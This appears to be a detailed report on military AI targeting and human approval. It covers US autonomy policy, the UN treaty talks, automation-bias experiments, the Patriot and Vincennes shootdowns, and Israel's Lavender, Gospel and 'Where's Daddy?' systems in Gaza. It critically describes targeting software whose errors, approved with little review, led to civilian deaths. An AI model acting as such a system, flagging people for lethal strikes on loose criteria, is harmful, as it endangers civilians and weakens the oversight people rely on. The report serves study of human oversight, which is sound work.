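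The argument from jamming is harder to answer. When an aircraft far behind enemy lines loses its link, it can either attack without approval or come back. A force whose aircraft always come back will sometimes lose battles, and delay can also lead to civilian deaths if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. Supporters of strict approval have to accept those losses or allow exceptions where civilians are very unlikely to be present. Their rule would then resemble the directive at sea and in the air, but would be much stricter on land wherever people live.

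### American policy since April 2026

OpenAI's contract requires human control only where law or department policy does, so its limit on autonomous weapons depends on a Pentagon directive. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not define "appropriate" or mention approval of each strike. If the Pentagon relaxes the directive, the contract's limit will probably become weaker too.

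The targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates AI initiating actions while people monitor, which suggests that policy is heading in that direction. NDTV quotes another passage, which states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also cautions against over-reliance on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

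This is a forecast in a chapter on the future of targeting, and it authorises nothing by itself. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. However, the public cannot check the forecast against the rest of the doctrine because the Pentagon has not released the document, although it is unclassified. The newest public edition dates from 2018.

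The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to produce a new version of Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The January 2023 text is the latest version whose contents are publicly known.

The memorandum gives some indication of what a new directive might require. Its stated policy is to speed up adoption and remove unnecessary barriers. It holds commanders accountable for respecting the Constitution and privacy law, and it calls for AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. A person on the loop can do that, so the definition doesn't require prior approval. The phrase "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors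 neglect it. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier that tried to enforce a stricter rule on human control through its software would therefore risk losing its contracts.

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would not change any rule on human judgement, but it would have a four-star headquarters pushing to field drones quickly and in large numbers. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a proposed commander. The command's mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means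 destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The Army has meanwhile ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review. The officials who conduct the senior reviews can expect many more requests, and a powerful command will be waiting for their answers.

The president can create the command alone and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress. According to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities" if Congress doesn't pass such a law.

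Congress could also write a requirement for human control into law, which the department could not then revise alone. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the annual defence bill meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The bill then ran into an unrelated dispute over Iran and the size of the budget. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, a Senate vote to open debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own version eight days later.

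### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Campaigners and many governments want a treaty built on a different phrase, "meaningful human control". Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, explain that this requires more than having a human formally in the loop. The person must also understand how the system is behaving, monitor it as it works, be able to intervene if it errs, and bear responsibility for the result. An officer who has only a confidence score and twenty seconds to decide is in the loop but hardly understands what the system has done. Some strikes that a person approved would fail this standard.

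States disagree about the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because "control" suggests some hold over a weapon after launch. Armies have for decades used fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody controls once they are fired. A former Pentagon official would drop terms such as "in the loop" because they imply continuous supervision that even ordinary weapons lack. The American term is "judgment", which a person can finish exercising before the weapon leaves the aircraft. Just Security notes that "meaningful" is no clearer than "appropriate". A treaty would have to specify how much an operator must understand and how quickly the operator must be able to intervene.

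States' interests matter at least as much as the wording of the rules. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, lists Russia and the United States among the leading developers that want fewer restrictions on such weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, a majority wanted to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which received little support.

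UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. At the next review conference, in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. About a hundred countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. After a week, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding that it would be binding.

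That is a little more than the 2021 conference produced, a mandate to "consider proposals" over ten days of meetings. But the countries that objected in November will have the same veto in 2028. The majority could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined those treaties, though, and would probably stay out of a separate agreement on autonomous weapons too.

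### Rules for targeting software

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender or the Maven Smart System, because a person approves the strikes. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap, though oddly it depends on where the software runs. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify possible targets, rank them and point them out to an operator, so its rules on testing, training and clear controls apply to a drone carrying software that does this. They apparently do not apply when similar software runs on a computer at headquarters and sends its list to a pilot, since the computer is not a weapon.

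*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a separate weapon system. The testing rules would then apply to it. The senior review probably would not, because software that leaves the choice of target to an operator would count as semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review.

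The Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI do cover targeting software. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, including verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. Some of the ten identify targets automatically or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa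 Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

For a while, a stricter American rule applied to estimating civilian casualties before a strike. A 2024 Biden administration framework barred agencies from using AI for this unless trained people oversaw the system and the agency had tested it rigorously. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the presidential memorandum behind that framework, along with its "associated guidance".

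The broadest international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty governments have endorsed. It applies to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Endorsing governments agree to test their systems, train the people who use them and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. The declaration is not legally binding and does not require a person to approve each strike.

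Public pressure may do little to prevent hasty approvals. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six uses of military AI. These included lethal decision support and lethal systems with a human in the loop. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, and support fell as automation increased. People seem reassured when a human makes the decision, but the survey doesn't show whether they would feel the same about an approver who spends a few seconds on each name in a long list.

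The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets much more demanding rules on human approval, but it excludes systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army uses face-matching software to find someone to kill, the Act does not require anyone to check the match. Many high-risk civilian systems must be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. When a civilian system picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database, the Act generally forbids acting on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although member states can relax this rule for police and border guards.

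## How many errors a human reviewer catches

The two-person check in the EU's AI Act only helps if the people checking a match usually notice when it is wrong. Nearly every promise that a human will make the final decision depends on the same ability to notice errors. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1990s, and military investigators studied it after American missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and a passenger jet. People catch most errors under some conditions and few under others, a difference that can amount to thousands of lives when the target list is long.

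### The arithmetic of a long list

In an example with invented numbers, a city of 1,000,000 people has 10,000 fighters. Software scores every resident and flags those above a threshold. It flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else, so its supplier could truthfully say that it classifies almost 99% of people correctly.

But the city has 99 other residents for every fighter, and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. It flags 9,000 fighters and 9,900 people who are not fighters. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 48%.

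That makes 18,900 names to review. Reviewers in Gaza reportedly took 20 seconds per name. At that rate, one person could finish in 105 hours, or less than three working weeks. At 30 minutes per name, one person would need 9,450 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work, and finishing within a week would take more than 230 reviewers.

How many civilians end up on the approved list depends on how many errors the reviewers catch:

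wrong approvals = wrong names × (1 − share caught)

| Share of errors caught | Wrong approvals | Approved names that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 48% |
| 20% | 7,920 | 53% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 65% |
| 90% | 990 | 90% |

Even reviewers who catch nine errors in ten approve 990 people who are not fighters. The last column shows the best case, because it assumes that reviewers never reject a real fighter by mistake. Reviewers make a list more accurate only if they can tell the wrong names from the right ones. Somebody who tossed a coin for each name would catch half the errors but also reject half the fighters, so the approved list would be no more accurate than the original.

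A second reviewer might help a lot. If two people check each name separately and each catches half the errors, a quarter of the errors, or 2,475, get past both. This assumes their mistakes are independent. If both read the same summary and it contains an outdated address, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed.

Changing the software can keep as many wrong names off the list as excellent reviewers can. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the residents who aren't fighters, the list would contain 990 wrong names before anyone reviewed it. The usual way to lower the rate of wrong flags is to raise the threshold for flagging someone, but the software then misses more fighters.

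### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer may follow the machine's wrong advice, for example by approving a wrong name (an error of commission), or overlook something because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is right.

Nearly all experiments on this have used civilians. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who did the same task in 2022. To make the groups comparable, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

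Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They learned to look at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each timed round. In the five easier timed rounds, they could still see enough to work out the right answer.

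In each round, participants first gave their own answer. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%. Both totals include trials in which the AI was right, so this error was impossible in some of them. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The difference is statistically significant, although the cadets' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

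According to the paper, cadets also rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures probably overstate how often participants distrusted the AI, because participants counted as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who identified the plane correctly and then heard the AI agree therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The AI was right in roughly half the trials, so 44% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. In most of those cases, they probably had the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

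The same way of counting makes the cadets look better than they were when the AI was wrong. A cadet who had independently made the AI's mistake and stuck with it did not count as biased, but on a target list that would still be a wrong approval. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easier timed rounds, then in about 23% of the trials with wrong advice they had already made the same mistake as the AI, and in another 8% they switched to it. On this rough estimate, they caught about 69% of the AI's errors, not 92%. In the invented city, that would mean about 3,100 wrong approvals instead of about 820.

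The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Either they had not learned the task or many weren't trying hard. The statistical adjustment includes practice scores, but it can't fully make up for such a large gap. The cadets may also differ from other people because of whom West Point admits, how it trains them, or the three years between the surveys. The paper says it cannot prove that training made the difference.

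The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration. It is generally sensible to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who respond to such labels are relying on whoever did the testing.

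Real approvers probably have an easier job than these cadets in some ways, since a staff officer may have more than ten seconds and can ask a colleague. But the cadets weren't under fire, and they gave their own answer before getting the AI's, whereas an approver sees the software's verdict along with the name on the target list. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, and its AI was wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, better targeting software would make fewer errors, but approvers would catch a smaller share of them.

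### When there is nothing to check against

Participants had much less information in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They played the operator of an armed drone and saw eight grey pictures of places, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

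The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the laboratory experiment reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and the 423 people in an online version did so in 67.3%. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3%, below chance, online.

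"Overtrust" may be slightly harsh. The participants were unsure of their memory, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and never found out whether the robot had been right before, so they had some reason to listen to a second opinion. But a review is no more effective when the reviewers have good reasons to defer. Here their agreement carried almost no information about whether a target was an enemy, because most of them adopted whatever the robot told them.

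These rates look far higher than those at West Point, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot contradicted the participant. If we count the West Point trials the same way, again using the practice scores as a rough guide, cadets gave in to about 11% of wrong contradictions and the civilians to about 35%. Much of the remaining gap is probably because West Point participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone players had only a fading memory. Initial confidence was also higher among people who held out against the robot (about 66 out of 100) than among those who gave in (about 49).

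Neither the drone players nor their task came from the military, so we can't estimate from the experiment how often a trained analyst would give in. But the results suggest what happens when an approver sees a confidence score and a short summary but not the intercepts and images behind them, because that approver's position is closer to the drone players' than to the cadets'. More time would not help the approver much unless they could spend it looking at something other than the summary.

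People may be warier when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the advice blindly, but people's accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence of what influenced them. Even an approver who makes every moral judgement personally can reach a terrible decision if the software has misidentified the people in a targeted house.

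Reviewers can also learn to make the same mistakes as a machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes experiments in which people classified images with help from a biased AI. People who had worked with the AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help, including on ambiguous images. An analyst who has spent months confirming software's picks may come to judge who looks like a militant by the same criteria as the software, which would make the analyst's opinion less useful as an independent check.

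### When people improve on the machine

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on its task, so averages across many experiments are also useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, which put scores from different tests on a common scale. On average, humans working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

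In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how armies describe approval. Results were worst when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as an approver does. On those tasks, humans and AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule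 the machine.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Humans with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks on them were small. Even so, the pattern is the same as in the 2024 analysis, which used an almost entirely different set of studies.

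It is unclear whether explaining the AI's reasoning helps people catch its errors, as designers often hope. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI's reasoning was explained. That doesn't necessarily mean they caught more errors. Explanations may persuade people to follow the AI more often, which raises their scores whenever the AI is better than they are.

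On this evidence, an approver is most useful when they know something relevant that the software doesn't. A local analyst might recognise that the "militant meeting" every Friday is a family lunch. An officer on another continent who has seen the same summary hundreds of times is more like the people judging hotel reviews, and is less likely to catch the error.

However, the averages weight all mistakes equally, but the law of war gives people the benefit of the doubt. An approver can only take names off a list, so even a poor one cannot add a wrong strike. In the invented city, the reviewer who tosses a coin makes the army less effective and wastes a lot of time, but also spares 4,950 people who are not fighters. A team that scores worse than the software alone may still be a better safeguard, if the list it receives stays the same.

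### Patriot and Vincennes

Two American air-defence disasters are the standard military examples of trusting a machine too much and too little. In both, people could have prevented the deaths.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, the system had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired under its rules for self-defence.

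Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby while leaving the control system in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But with the system in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire by itself, which the officer either didn't know or forgot in the rush. The missile fired at the false track hit an American F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

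Automatic mode was partly to blame for the 2003 Patriot incidents. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel thought the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. But according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and fired after a person confirmed the wrong target.

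The army had prepared its crews badly for that role. It had reduced their training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to have done very well. The remaining training was mostly rote drills, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley had warned about such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the army's investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley concludes that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in practice fully automated.

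The army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question it. But as of 2017, Hawley still considered the training too short, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when something unfamiliar happened. The job is also unnatural, and an army general described it to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

People can also make fatal errors when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, had data showing a slow plane climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew concluded that it was flying at the speed of a fighter and descending towards them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes'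 Crew*. The captain ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

The navy, unlike the army, trained its sailors to be sceptical of their equipment. CSET quotes a manual warning that the system for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning, and several sailors usually took part in identifying an aircraft. Despite this emphasis on human judgement, the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had suggested there would be an attack on the weekend the airliner was shot down. The crew was under fire and expecting a fighter, and apparently mistook the airliner for one.

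Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected the system's correct output. That may overstate how deliberate the crew's error was. *The Vicennes incident*, which uses data from the navy's investigation, examines whether sailors mixed up the computer's track numbers for the airliner and another aircraft. If so, they may have trusted the display but read out the altitude of the wrong plane. The Pentagon's response fits either explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, it planned to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests, and it disciplined nobody.

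Designers of approval procedures could not have helped both crews with the same general instruction to trust or doubt the machine. Trusting it more would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm in Iraq. Both crews needed a quick way to check whether the machine was right that time, using a source other than the display that had produced the error or confused them.

### Time, incentives and the freedom to refuse

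Independent evidence is of little use to an approver who has no time to look at it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for borderline cases or for the types of answer that the AI seemed to grade badly. Some concentrated on answers they found easy and pleasant to mark.

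Reviewers who are short of time can reasonably check only some entries if they know where the machine tends to go wrong, but with a target list they often won't know. An entry may be wrong because the phone it relies on changed hands last month, yet look like the safest one to skip because it has a high confidence score and a tidy summary.

Repetition makes reviewers less attentive, even when each decision takes only a moment. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that often stopped with a poorly explained error message and asked the operator to press P to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to pressing P, sometimes hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated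 overdoses. A reviewer is likely to form the same habit if their first thousand approvals lead to no visible problem.

Experience only partly protects reviewers against automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram. But in a 1998 study of pilots, the experienced ones were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. One possible reason is that people reasonably learn to stop checking after years of working with reliable equipment.

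Incentives can push approvers to reject sound recommendations or to accept bad ones. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. A judge who frees someone who then commits a murder can expect headlines, while few people hear about a jailed defendant who would have been harmless. An officer reviewing targets faces a similar imbalance. Colleagues will remember who took a fighter off the list if that fighter later kills soldiers, but when an officer removes a civilian, nobody learns that the decision was right.

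Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's standing procedures may also tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who follows those procedures is not showing automation bias, so training the officer to be more sceptical would not solve the problem. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because their participants could disagree with the machine without consequences, while a real approver may have to explain to a superior why they removed items from the list.

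Faas and colleagues draw on a theory that an effective overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the intention to do the job properly. All four are necessary. On this theory, a rested, well-informed officer who cannot refuse a target catches no errors, and neither does one who can refuse but sees only a score.

### How review can make the list worse

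In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) uses this evidence to argue against the way governments use human review. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes entirely by itself, so an agency can avoid the restrictions by having someone click a button. Others let officials overrule the machine. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much.

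Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. In London, police officers who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man based on a match that was plainly wrong. Officials who do overrule algorithms often make the decision worse. Studies have also found that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

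The finding on training is compatible with the West Point results, although the two seem to conflict. Cadets undergo years of military education, but they still followed some wrong advice. Patriot crews were also trained, and their training taught them to trust the system. Knowing only that personnel are trained is therefore not enough to predict how many errors they will catch.

Green's evidence is a limited guide to war because it comes mostly from courts, police forces and welfare agencies. Much of it also concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a drone crew or an informant may be able to find out before a strike whether children are living in a house. Green also mentions a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who used software to screen reports of child neglect overruled many of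 its errors.

Green's other criticism is that promising human review makes people more comfortable using a flawed algorithm and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who approved its output. This holds even if reviewers are fairly good. Suppose a commander in the invented city lowers the threshold because reviewers will be checking the names anyway, and the software now wrongly flags 2% of the other residents instead of 1%. The list then contains 19,800 wrong names. If the reviewers catch half of them, they approve the other 9,900, which is as many wrong names as the original list contained before any review.

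If the list is fixed, review can only remove wrong names, but commanders who expect review may produce a longer and worse list. The promise of review may also influence whether they adopt software like Maven, which American forces relied on in Iran.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm in writing, and show evidence that its form of human review works, before the public and its representatives approve the system. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use without frequent corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. For a target list, an agency could test its human review by mixing in the files of people already known to be civilians and counting how many the reviewers approve.

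## Gaza: target lists approved by people

About two weeks into the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants. They concluded that the program was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. *Lavender*, Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call, is the source of this account and is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war.

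The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted about 240. Until then, the army had reserved the term "human target" for senior militants whom it was willing to kill at home even if civilians were present. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was senior, then find out where they lived and when they were home. Officers could do this for a few dozen people. After the attack, the officers say, the army applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, and nobody could investigate tens of thousands of people one by one.

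The six officers are anonymous, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what they said. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for its December 2024 investigation. Many of them also withheld their names, in one case because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

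### Lavender

Lavender estimates how likely a person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza. It draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers trained it on data about known militants, and it then looked for the traits they shared in everyone else. It gave almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's rating, as could frequent changes of phone or address.

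People set the threshold. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the threshold depended partly on demand. According to B., superiors shouted for more targets, and the army attacked at a lower score on days when there weren't enough. At its peak, the list held 37,000 names. B. said the broader settings brought in police officers and civil defence workers, who helped the Hamas government but hardly endangered soldiers.

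Some of the errors came from the training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A program trained this way will give high scores to other people who communicate like civil defence workers. Lavender also flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

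For suspected junior militants, the officers say, the human step was a single check that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. could do the check by listening to the target's voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target, and did dozens a day. B. thought a person doing this had "zero added value as a human" and merely stamped the target as approved. The check could not reveal that a man on the list was a teacher or a policeman. An estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill came afterwards.

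### The Gospel

The Gospel, Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places to attack. The Washington Post describes it as software built on hundreds of algorithms that search a shared store of intercepted messages, satellite footage and social media. It produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One of its tools searches years of satellite pictures for small changes in farmland that might mean Hamas has buried a rocket launcher. A former military leader said this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

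An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the army's list of places it can strike. Before the army adopted the software, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then reviewed it. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, has taken part in such reviews. According to the defence-technology association AFCEA, he wrote in an article for a West Point research centre that commanders may disregard the Gospel's suggestions.

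The people who vetted targets had reasons to work quickly. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, a 2023 investigation, quotes someone from the army's targeting centre who said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and "are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a day.

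The Gospel and Lavender overlap, although Abraham distinguishes them by saying that the Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people. +972 Magazine's earlier sources said that the Gospel also recommended the homes of suspected militants, and The Washington Post reports that estimates from the various algorithms fed into the Gospel. An address that an officer received could therefore be based on a mistake about a person.

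### Where's Daddy?

"Where's Daddy?" is one of several programs that track people already on a list. It does not assess whether they are militants. Someone enters the names, and the software tracks thousands of people at once and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing.

The tracking system involves people mostly at the beginning, when somebody decides whom to track. Sources told Abraham that officers entered several thousand people in the first two weeks, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank crews and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that tracking later extended to everyone Lavender had marked. Fairly junior officers could add names. One of them noticed that the number of attacks had fallen, added about 1,200 people without asking anyone, and later called this "a serious decision".

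Alerts also go out of date. In one case the target was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three of Abraham's sources said they had seen a strike on a private home whose intended target turned out not to be there.

### What the reported figures imply

If Lavender was right about 90% of 37,000 people, it was wrong about 3,700. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The army checked a sample of the people the program had flagged, so the 90% measures precision.

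The figure of 3,700 is rough, and there are reasons to think it is too low. With a sample of 400 names, sampling error alone would be about three percentage points either way, or between 2,600 and 4,800 wrong names. More importantly, the army kept changing the threshold. If it took the sample at a high threshold and later lowered the threshold to reach 37,000 names, the longer list would have contained a larger share of mistakes. The checkers were also looking for affiliation with Hamas, and if they used that term as loosely as the developers did, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

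The sample may have missed all mistakes about who was using a phone. Lavender could correctly identify a man who had since given his phone to a son or an older brother, and the army would then track and bomb the wrong person. B. said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's errors. People in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, and another source said no automatic system could be fully relied on to match numbers to people.

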